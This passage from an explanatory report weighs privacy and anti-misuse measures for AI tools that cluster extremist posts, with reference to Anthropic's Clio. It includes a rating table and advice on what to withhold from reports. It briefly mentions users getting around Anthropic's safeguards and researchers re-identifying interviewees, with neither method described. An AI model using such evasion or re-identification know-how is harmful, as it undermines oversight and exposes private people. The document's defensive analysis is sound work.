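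Auditors would also need to read some of the original posts. Anthropic found that errors in Clio's categories are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind them. Some questions that worked well on a public set of conversations produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations. Tools that track public posts are easier to check, since auditors can compare a sample of posts with their labels.

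If a tool deletes posts and account names after, say, 90 days, a future government can't search years of stored posts under a broader definition of extremism. It could collect old posts again if they were still online, but not ones that users had deleted. But researchers also couldn't recheck old results or use the deleted data to study new questions. Keeping monthly counts for each narrative would preserve some history without a record of who said what.

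People can appeal a mistake only if they know that a tool has flagged them. Telling everyone immediately could warn someone who is planning an attack, so an agency might delay the notice or let an independent body check the file on the flagged person's behalf. If someone wins an appeal, the agency should correct every copy of the record, including any it has sent to other agencies.

The table shows how far each measure could limit the three kinds of misuse. The ratings are judgements, and most of the evidence is indirect:

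| Measure | Choosing propaganda | Watching critics | Harassing or mislabelling people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | No | Partly | Yes | Tests on chatbot conversations |
| Automatic privacy checks | No | No | Partly | Tests on chatbot conversations, with mixed results |
| Differential privacy | No | Partly | Yes | Tests on chatbot conversations, with some loss of detail |
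| Codes instead of names | No | A little | Partly | Tests on other data show that people can still be identified |
| No scores or account lists | A little | Yes | Yes | No known test |
| Separate, logged lookups | No | Partly | Partly | Anthropic separates the two uses, but there is no known test against misuse |
| Human review before action | No | Partly | Partly | The German audit found many wrong flags, but also that a model's reasons can sway a reviewer |
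| Outside audit | No | Only if it covers internal use | Partly | One short audit of Clio's published results |
| Deletion dates | A little | Partly | Partly | No known test |
| Appeals | No | Partly | Partly | Catt won, but it took more than eight years |

These measures mostly protect the people who wrote the posts, so they do little against propagandists, who may not care who those people are. A summary that identifies nobody can still show a propagandist which storyline is spreading. Limiting this misuse depends more on what the team chooses to publish.

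### What to leave out of a published report

Exact slogans are good candidates for removal from reports, because a propagandist can reuse them and anyone can search for a quoted post and perhaps find its author. A report could instead paraphrase the storyline, as the one-sentence cluster labels do.

Paraphrasing posts makes the report harder to check, however, because readers can't tell whether a label fits posts they never see. If a model gets coded language wrong, its paraphrase will also be misleading. Moderators also need the exact wording of a slogan to find copies of it. A team could treat slogans like coded terms, quoting the well-known ones and restricting access to the newest.

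Readers usually lose very little when a team leaves out the names of private accounts. The team has a better reason to name politicians, large public channels and fake accounts run by a state, because other researchers can then check the evidence and platforms can investigate the accounts. The team should be confident about an account before naming it, since a correction may not reach everyone who saw the accusation.

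Findings about which messages work best are harder to handle. A ranking of extremist slogans by persuasiveness would save a propagandist the work of testing them, but people who answer extremist claims also need to know what persuades an audience. One compromise is to publish which replies work and give the ranking only to people preparing a response. Restricting the ranking would slow down other researchers who want to repeat the experiment.

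Teams may also want to keep some technical settings private. Tamkin and colleagues didn't publish the exact number of clusters that Clio uses, because coordinated groups could use it to estimate how much activity would escape notice. Schneider and colleagues did publish their settings, which let readers see how much the number of narratives depended on the minimum cluster size.

In its 2026 studies, Anthropic published most of the clusters about misuse but removed details of how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. Any team that leaves things out should also say what it changed and why, because readers could otherwise mistake a gap in the report for a lack of extremist activity.

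It isn't clear how much protection such omissions provide. Li identified six scientists from a set of interviews and withheld details of the method. Lermen and colleagues still built their own system and identified nine from the same interviews. They followed Li's example and withheld their prompts and tools to prevent misuse. Li's omissions didn't prevent other experts from getting a similar result, but withholding details may still hinder people with less skill.
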